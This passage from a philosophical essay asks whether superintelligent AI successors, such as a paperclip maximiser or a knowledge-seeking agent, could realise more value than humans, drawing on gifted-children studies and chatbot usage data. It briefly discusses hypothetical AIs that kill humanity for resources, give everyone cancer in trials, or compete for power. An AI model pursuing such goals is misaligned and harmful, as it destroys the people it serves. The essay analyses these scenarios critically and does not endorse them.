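If organising a galaxy has value only when something good comes of it, the same requirement would rule out golf, chess and most mountaineering, which people admire even though their ends are trivial. Hurka borrows Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants a ball in a hole could walk over and drop it in. Nobody needs the ball to be there, just as nobody needs a galaxy of paperclips, but Hurka thinks excellence at golf is good in itself because the game is difficult.

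Hurka considers a milder rule for people horrified at the idea that difficulty could improve a genocide. On this rule, only activities with good or neutral aims gain value from being difficult. This excludes a maximiser that kills us for our atoms, at least if we count the killing among its aims. But a maximiser launched into an empty galaxy has a neutral aim, so its activity can still gain value from being difficult.

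Perfectionism also faces von Kriegstein's objection that perfectionists can derive a plausible list of goods from our capacities only by using such a list at every stage to shape the theory. A perfectionist who requires the end to be worthwhile seems to confirm this, because the judgement that paperclips are not worthwhile doesn't come from the idea of exercising a capacity.

Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, accepts that perfectionism should be "evaluative all the way down" but denies that this makes it circular. He distinguishes claims that a capacity is valuable, such as the capacity for impartial moral judgement, from claims about which ways of using it are good for its owner, such as becoming a conscientious judge or a political activist. The first kind helps to explain the second, and the second is evidence for the first, so neither merely repeats the other. This seems right,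 but it counts against the argument from ability. If some ways of using a capacity are worth far more than others, we can't tell how much value a being realises just from knowing that it has a great capacity and uses it constantly.

### Love of the good, and balance

The example of golf suggests that the maximiser's attitude matters as well as its goal. Hurka finds two sources of value in games: they are difficult, and a devoted player chooses them *for* their difficulty, the property that makes them good. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. The maximiser is like the farmer, because it would abandon all its skills as soon as it found an easier way to make paperclips, and it would value its understanding of physics only as a tool.

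Hurka argues in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) that virtue consists in caring about good things for their own sakes. On that account the maximiser has no virtue, because it doesn't want anyone to be happy or to know anything except as a step towards paperclips. Adding virtue to the list of goods therefore gives Ruth something the machine lacks.

Ruth's love of her pupils' learning doesn't add enough value to close the gap with the maximiser. Hurka thinks an attitude always has less value than its object, and considers the idea that it might have up to half as much. If Ruth teaches 1,200 pupils and what each of them learns is worth 100 units, loving their learning for its own sake adds at most 60,000 units to her score, bringing it to about 69,000. The maximiser's score is still roughly 450,000 times as high. Vice can lower that score if there are victims, since indifference to the death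 of humanity is plausibly a very great evil, but this doesn't apply in an empty galaxy.

A perfectionist could instead make virtue a condition, so that an achievement counts for little unless the achiever cares about something worth caring about, whether the end or the activity itself. This seems the most promising of the repairs, because it preserves the value of the golfer's achievement and gives the maximiser's little value even in an empty galaxy. But it also implies that a mathematician who proves a theorem only to humiliate her rival has achieved hardly anything, even if her proof is superb. Perhaps spite reduces the value of her work without eliminating it, but then the maximiser may also keep a fraction of its 31 billion units, and a small fraction would be enough to exceed the value of Ruth's achievement.

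Requiring balance works better on paper. Kauppinen's invented scores for the diplomat Angela ran from 0 to 100 on three capacities, with a penalty for imbalance. A being that scored 100 on the most central capacity and 0 on the others would get 150 before the penalty and about 17 after it, compared with Angela's 145 if she retires early. Controlling more stars wouldn't raise the being's score, because the scale stops at 100. But the same calculation would also give a low score to a composer who gave up friends and family for her music, and many people think such a life can be magnificent. Hurka treats two opposite ideals as plausible at first sight, the well-rounded life and the life that pursues one good as far as possible. It's also odd to mark the maximiser down for neglecting friendship if it never had the capacity for it.

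### What kind of thing is it?

One response to that last difficulty is to judge each thing by the standards of its own kind. Aristotelians often say that the good of any natural thing is to develop its nature, so that an oak does well as an oak and a human being as a human being. This is a problem for successionists, because a splendid oak isn't better than a mediocre person merely because it comes closer to the ideal for its kind, and a superb AI wouldn't be better than a person on those grounds either.

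An AI has no obvious nature, though. One could classify the maximiser as a paperclip-maker, a computer program, an agent or a rational being, and how well it does varies greatly with the classification. For example, it is the best possible paperclip-maker.

An AI's excellence at making paperclips is like a knife's sharpness. Sharpness makes a knife good of its kind and is good for the cook, but nothing is good for the knife itself, which loses nothing by going blunt. An AI's excellence at its job likewise primarily benefits whoever wanted the job done. It differs from sharpness only if the AI has a good of its own, as it might if it can feel, or if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that some systems have beliefs and desires. Even then, doing its job well might not be good for it, just as a slave's excellence at picking cotton is no reason to think that picking cotton is what makes his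 life go well.

If we classify the AI as a rational being, the same standard applies to it as to us. Gilabert goes further and doesn't appeal to kinds at all. He thinks a person's good depends on that individual's valuable features, whether or not other creatures share them. If we found sophisticated reasoning on a distant planet, we wouldn't conclude that reasoning was no longer part of a good human life. He also suggests that we might have reason to give ourselves a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar. On this view, an AI with valuable capacities could have a very good life, whatever its origin.

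Whether the maximiser reasons *well* then depends on what reason is for. Aristotle called the ability to find the means to any goal "cleverness", and he distinguished it from practical wisdom, which also requires a good goal. The orthogonality thesis is about cleverness. A perfectionist who takes practical wisdom to be the central capacity can say that the maximiser barely exercises it, but she then has to defend a standard for goals, as Gilabert was willing to do.

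### With nobody there to notice

The maximisers described so far could be conscious or not. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society more economically and technologically advanced than ours in which no one is conscious, so nobody is there to benefit. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. Most readers find this bleak, whether or not the society makes anything as trivial as paperclips.

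A successionist must decide whether such a society could be a worthy heir. Faggella says no, since he requires consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, don't want humanity to end, but they propose artificial successors as insurance in case climate change or an incurable virus wipes us out. These would be humanoid robots that learn to imitate our salient characteristics and carry on what is best in us. Lavazza and Vilaça say these heirs should be at least sentient or rational. The paperclip maximiser is rational on an ordinary understanding of the word, so it would qualify even if it weren't sentient.

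They also suggest that a superintelligence that wiped us out would be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what we have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had both good and bad descendants.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a reply to Lavazza and Vilaça, the philosopher Alexandre Erler grants that a human-ending AI might conceivably make a tolerable successor but thinks it unlikely. In the standard scenarios, the system is typically not conscious and relentlessly pursues a goal we gave it, by means we didn't foresee. He takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer gives everyone cancer to speed up its trials. Erler says we designed such a system as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities Lavazza and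 Vilaça want in a successor.

The fact that an AI was built as a tool does not quite show that it would be a worthless successor, since things can acquire qualities that nobody designed into them. Friendship and mathematics, for example, were not goals of natural selection. Erler's doubt about the "super-successor" still seems sound, because an AI that had every human book in its memory would incorporate much of what we have done in roughly the way that a library does. The maximiser might keep Shakespeare's works only because they could help it sell paperclips.

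Erler then asks what successors without experience would be worth even if they behaved well. He accepts for the sake of argument that some goods, such as knowledge, virtue and satisfied desires, are not fundamentally tied to experience, but he doubts that they have much value when there is no experience at all. In his first example, someone offers you many extra years of life in a condition like a sleepwalker's, unaware of what you are doing. You could acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano extraordinarily well or finish your novel, though neither you nor anyone else would consciously read it. Erler thinks few of us would accept. In his second example, systems like AlphaZero keep advancing science, art and even morality, but there is no conscious observer to notice.

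A perfectionist can answer that Erler is asking the wrong question, because what we would choose for ourselves depends on what we would enjoy, and perfectionism is the view that some things are good whether or not anyone enjoys them. Knowledge doesn't have to be felt. A mathematician still knows her theorem while asleep, and a good driver can get home while thinking about something else. Robert Nozick's experience machine seems to support this reply. It would give us the experience of curing cancer or climbing Everest while we floated in a laboratory, and many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to know and achieve things, not merely feel as if they did.

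But the people who refuse Nozick's machine want real achievements that they also experience. Their refusal shows that experience isn't the only thing they value, but leaves open whether anything has much value without it. The sleeping mathematician was awake when she understood the proof. Anna's case doesn't settle the matter either. Her papers stayed in a drawer and helped nobody, but she spent forty years coming to see why her theorems were true. If she had written every page while sleepwalking and never read one, it would be much harder to say that her life contained more of value than Clara's.

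One way to respect both intuitions is to place the value in the combination. Hurka finds in Mill the view that pleasure alone has little worth, as do activities such as reading poetry, but that reading poetry with pleasure is much better. Requiring pleasure seems too strict, since a novelist who writes through grief may achieve a great deal without enjoying any of it. Requiring awareness is more plausible. A perfectionist could then give a little credit to an unconscious proof and reserve the rest for a proof that somebody consciously understands.

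Lavazza and Vilaça offer the best case for unconscious successors. If there is life elsewhere, they write, our knowledge and skills could be a gift to visitors who arrive after we are gone, so value could endure even if our successors had no experience. The visitors would presumably be conscious, however, and the gift would be worth having because they would understand it, so until they arrived the robots would be preserving knowledge that nobody could appreciate.

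If the maximiser were conscious and felt a surge of joy with each new paperclip, a hedonist would have to call its galaxy a great success. A perfectionist could agree that the joy is good, as she could for a man who was blissfully happy counting blades of grass, and still find very little of the knowledge or achievement she values in what the maximiser enjoys.

### A machine that wants to know

Instead of a paperclip maximiser, successionists can imagine a superintelligence that seeks knowledge for its own sake. AI theorists have described such an agent mathematically. It resembles AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but it seeks information about the world instead of reward.

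This agent does much better than the maximiser on nearly every test. Perfectionists since Aristotle have prized its end. It cares about a real good for its own sake, so on Hurka's account it has at least one virtue. Greater ability would also matter, because an abler seeker would discover more. If it is conscious and delights in what it finds, a perfectionist has strong reason to think its existence very good.

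But the details of its goal matter a great deal. An agent that simply collected facts might spend a century counting grains of sand, and one that sought surprise might watch a screen of random dots for ever. An interviewer at Harvard once asked Hurka whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. In the Hurka lecture, he now answers that such knowledge has minimal value, and that further truths of a kind one already knows may add next to nothing. An agent that shared his view would look for general laws that explain many different things. It would gain less and less as it found them, so its advantage over human science might be large without being astronomical.

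Curiosity is also compatible with great cruelty. A being that cared only about knowledge might take the Earth apart to build a better telescope, or run Russell's cancer trial purely out of interest in the results. Bostrom warned that even a goal that now seems desirable could lead to a "false utopia" in which things essential to human flourishing were irreversibly lost. He recommended that designers make philanthropy a superintelligence's top goal, and that every human being, and probably many other sentient creatures, receive a significant share of its kindness.

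## Gifted children and deployed chatbots: does ability predict what gets done?

The paperclip maximiser uses great ability for a worthless end, while a curious superintelligence might use it for a good one. Successionists can accept this, along with what perfectionists say about sleeping experts and stored weights, and still have a strong reply. They can say that ability is evidence of future excellence, even though nobody values it when it is idle. When universities admit students with top marks, they expect those students to do good work, and they are usually right. If AIs will be far abler than people, we should expect a future in their hands to contain far more knowledge and achievement, even if nobody can say which theorems they will prove.

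### Ability as a bet

The reply is about expected value, which one finds by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning £500 has an expected value of 50p. The expected value of a being's excellence, V, is the product of three factors:

$$E[V] = P(A) \times P(C \mid A) \times E[Q \mid A, C]$$

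- P(A) is the chance that an activity of the right kind takes place, such as trying to understand something or carrying out a difficult project.
- P(C | A) is the chance that the activity, if it takes place, meets the conditions for excellence. For a proof, these might include understanding the theorem and reaching it through competence.
- E[Q | A, C] is the amount and quality of excellence to expect if both of those things happen.

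For a whole life, the first factor becomes the share of time the being spends on such activities. As a simplification, any activity that fails the conditions counts for zero in the formula.

Great ability raises the third factor, but the reply works only if the other two are not so low that they cancel the gain. After their last examination, Clara's future work in mathematics had the same expected value as Anna's, but Clara then gave the subject up, so her first factor turned out to be zero.

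### What became of the gifted children

Psychologists have studied for a century how well early ability predicts later accomplishment. In 1921 Lewis Terman of Stanford University began looking for the brightest schoolchildren in California, mostly by asking teachers to nominate pupils and then testing them. He selected 856 boys and 672 girls, nearly all with an IQ of 135 or more. He followed them until he died in 1956, and his successors continued for decades.

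As a group, Terman's gifted children did well. Well over half finished college, compared with about 8% of the general population at the time, and more than fifty of the men became college or university teachers. But others became policemen, typists and filing clerks, and about half of the women were housewives in middle age, at a time when many professions were hard for women to enter. Terman concluded that intellect and achievement were "far from perfectly correlated". None of the group won a Nobel Prize, though two boys he had tested and turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the physics prize. Nobel Prizes are so rare that this is weak evidence against the tests, but it does show that they can miss people who go on to do exceptional work.

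One of Terman's comparisons bears directly on the first factor. Three judges read the records of 730 of the men and rated each by how far he had *used* his intellectual ability, giving little weight to income. Terman and his colleague Melita Oden then compared the 150 highest-rated men with the 150 lowest-rated. The two groups differed little in childhood IQ. The higher-rated men were more persistent and self-confident, had more definite goals, and tended to come from better-educated families.

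The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gives stronger support to the successionist. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, researchers started the study in 1971, planned to run it for 50 years, and enrolled more than 5,000 people in five groups. They found most participants by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test designed for students about to leave high school, because ordinary school tests are too easy to tell very able children apart.

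David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 on 1,650 of the participants, all of whom had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, about forty years after the test. Together, the participants had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, a far higher share than in the general population. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test*, which summarises some of this research, reports that students identified through talent searches earned PhDs at 50 times the general rate. Another analysis of the participants found that, even within the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 accomplished more as adults. The balance between their mathematical and verbal scores also helped to predict whether they would publish a novel or obtain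 a patent.

A successionist can fairly say that greater ability predicted greater accomplishment as far up the scale as the researchers could measure. But nearly 96% of the 1,650 participants did not have tenure at a major research university. Many no doubt did excellent work elsewhere or raised children well, and neither tenure nor a PhD is itself a form of excellence. Still, a great deal of what an adult will do can't be predicted from a childhood score.

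Creative work is harder still to predict from intelligence. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* describes a study that tested 69 Minnesota high-school students in 1959 and followed up two-thirds of them seven years later. Their scores on a test of creative thinking correlated with their later creative achievements at between 0.34 and 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For intelligence, school results and classmates' opinions, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.37 would account for about 14% of the differences between people's achievements, and the sample was tiny. *The Road to Creative Achievement* reports a similar pattern in a reanalysis covering up to 20 years, in which creative potential was the best predictor but intelligence added something to the prediction.

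These studies are also biased toward overstating how well ability predicts accomplishment. Terman wrote letters of recommendation for some of his subjects, and talent searches lead to special courses, so some of the accomplishments may be due to this help rather than to ability.

For the argument about AI, it matters more that everyone in these studies was human. Terman's children could all understand what they learnt, and they grew up among people who valued learning and paid for it. They went to school, needed to earn a living and had some curiosity of their own. Because they had high ability and few lacked the motivation to use it, differences in ability could show up in what they achieved. Ability would be a much worse guide to achievement among AI systems that might use it for worthless ends or not use it at all.

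### What chatbots spend their time on

AI systems already have a good deal of ability, so one can look at what they do with it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study, used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week.

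By June 2025, nearly three-quarters of the messages had nothing to do with paid work. About 29% asked for practical guidance, such as a workout plan, roughly a quarter asked for information, and a similar share asked for help with writing. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, summarise or translate text that the user had supplied. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages, computer programming 4.2% and mathematical calculation 3%.

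OpenAI now regularly publishes its own usage figures. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that between June 2025 and September 2026 writing fell from 25.7% of messages to 21.4%, while seeking information rose from 18.3% to 20.2%. In those fifteen months OpenAI's models settled open Erdős problems, but people kept asking for much the same things. The figures leave out ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which is probably where the gains in ability changed usage most.

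People use Anthropic's Claude for different things at different times. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly half at weekends.

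Counting conversations understates how much demanding work the models do, however. Among work conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many. Building one app therefore takes about as much processing as fifteen explanations. Claude also used more tokens on the kinds of output where users left more to its judgement. So a successionist can say that the models spend more of their running time on hard tasks than the list of topics suggests.

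How much of this time goes to knowing and achieving depends on how strictly one counts. If any competent use of language and knowledge qualifies, nearly all of it does. A stricter perfectionist would point out that when ChatGPT explains photosynthesis to a student, only the student learns something new. ChatGPT may have given the same explanation thousands of times that day. A good teacher repeating a lesson deserves credit for teaching it well, but she doesn't gain new knowledge each time.

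A strict count should do best in scientific research. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that 33.7% of the sessions on Claude's general products were for analysing data and 32% for writing and communication. Only 4.2% were for developing ideas and hypotheses, which takes up about 7.1% of researchers' own time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher among the activities that matter to results. They may come up with ideas themselves because they enjoy it or because Claude's ideas are not good enough, but we can't tell which from the figures.

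A fair comparison for these shares is how real people spend their time, not someone who does nothing but think. People sleep, commute and watch television, and most never work on a scientific hypothesis. A chatbot that spent a tenth of its time on serious thought might do better than many of us.

### Who chooses

The usage figures reflect what customers want. Chatterji and colleagues compared their figure of 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT with an earlier figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. They attributed the difference partly to the two companies having different users, and partly to the Claude study leaving out conversations unrelated to work. ChatGPT and Claude can both program well, so ability can't explain why Claude is used so much more for code.

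Customers also decide when the models work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the AI agents that Anthropic's employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff outside technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026), the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. That waiting lowers the first factor in the formula because of a shortage of human attention rather than a lack of ability.

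A successionist can use all of this in reply. Suppose a distinguished chemist flees a war and drives a taxi in a foreign city. Her work depends on what her passengers need, and nobody would use it to predict what she would do with a laboratory. Similarly, an AI that is mostly asked for recipes and cover letters might do something far better if it could choose. This reply succeeds against anyone who treats the usage figures as a prediction of how successors would live.

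But the chemist had a career before the war, and we know from her papers what she does when she is free. We have no such record for AI. AI systems have so far done mathematics on request too. Bloom chose the Erdős problems that Astra worked on, and Astra would have proved nothing if nobody had asked, because a language model does nothing until something prompts it. Without customers, a successor would write no recipes or cover letters, and it would prove no theorems either unless it had its own reason to prove them.

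There is a little evidence about what models do without a task. In 2025 Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with almost no instructions. According to the model's system card (the company's report on its safety tests), 90 to 100% of the conversations turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. Most then moved on to cosmic unity, and some ended in emoji or blank messages. A perfectionist might approve of the subject, but the conversations produced no results. This is weak evidence, because Claude Opus 4 is an old model and an open-ended chat is very different from a free life.

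Whether a successor that chose for itself would choose well depends on its goals, which need not improve as its intelligence grows. Circumstances could also determine what it does. If successors have to compete for power and resources, as Sutton's forecast suggests, those that spend their time on geometry may lose out to those that spend it acquiring power and resources. Successionists can answer that humans also compete and still do geometry. That answer would be stronger if they could identify something in AI that motivates it as curiosity motivates humans.

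### The sums

The following numbers are invented, and they show only how the factors combine. Let 1 be the excellence an average person realises. Imagine a machine with 100 times a person's ability, and suppose for now that the amount and quality of its excellence rise in proportion. It spends a tenth of the share of its time that a person does on knowing and achieving. There is a 5% chance that its activity meets the conditions for excellence, which we take for granted in the person's case. Its expected value is

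$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$$

or half that of the person. Changing the factors gives these results:

| Ability (person = 1) | Share of time on knowing and achieving (person = 1) | Chance that the conditions hold | Expected value (person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 9 |
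| 100 | 1 | 90% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 50 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so ability matters no more than the others. With 100 times human ability, the machine comes out ahead whenever the other two factors multiply to more than 1%, which is a low threshold. If it would spend as much of its time as we do on worthwhile things, and had a 90% chance of understanding and caring about them, its expected value would be 90 times the person's. Someone who already believes those two things about AI should find the expected-value reply convincing. But the evidence for those beliefs would have to be about machine minds and goals, and higher test scores don't provide it.

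The successionist's best hope is in the last row. The chance that the conditions hold can't rise above 100%, and a day has only 24 hours, but ability might keep rising for a very long time. If it rises far enough, it will outweigh any fixed pessimism about the other factors.

This assumes that excellence rises in proportion to ability, which many perfectionists would reject. If it rose with the square root of ability, the machine with 10,000 times our ability would score 0.5 again, and the one with 100 times would score 0.05. On Hirji's view that an achievement counts by how close it comes to the achiever's own limits, extra ability adds nothing by itself, and both machines would score 0.005. The successionist could also propose making more machines, since a thousand scoring 0.5 each would total 500. But that total would depend on the number of minds, and enough ordinary minds could reach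 it too.

The expected value also leaves out how the outcomes are distributed. If the doubt is whether machines of this kind can understand anything, the answer will probably be the same for all of them. The first row then means a 5% chance of 10 times the human value and a 95% chance that no such machine ever produces any value. An investor with a thousand separate bets can afford to lose most of them, but a species that hands over its future bets only once, and many people would refuse that bet even if its expected value were several times the human value.

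Successionists who accept gambles based on expected value still have to compare betting now with betting later. Suppose a century of research raised the chance that the conditions hold from 5% to 50%, either by showing how to build machines that meet them or by ruling out machines that don't. The machine in the first row would then be worth 5 instead of 0.5. Bostrom thought far longer delays were worth accepting for a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. Until somebody can measure the second factor, the expected-value argument supports studying AI minds more than it supports handing the world over to them.
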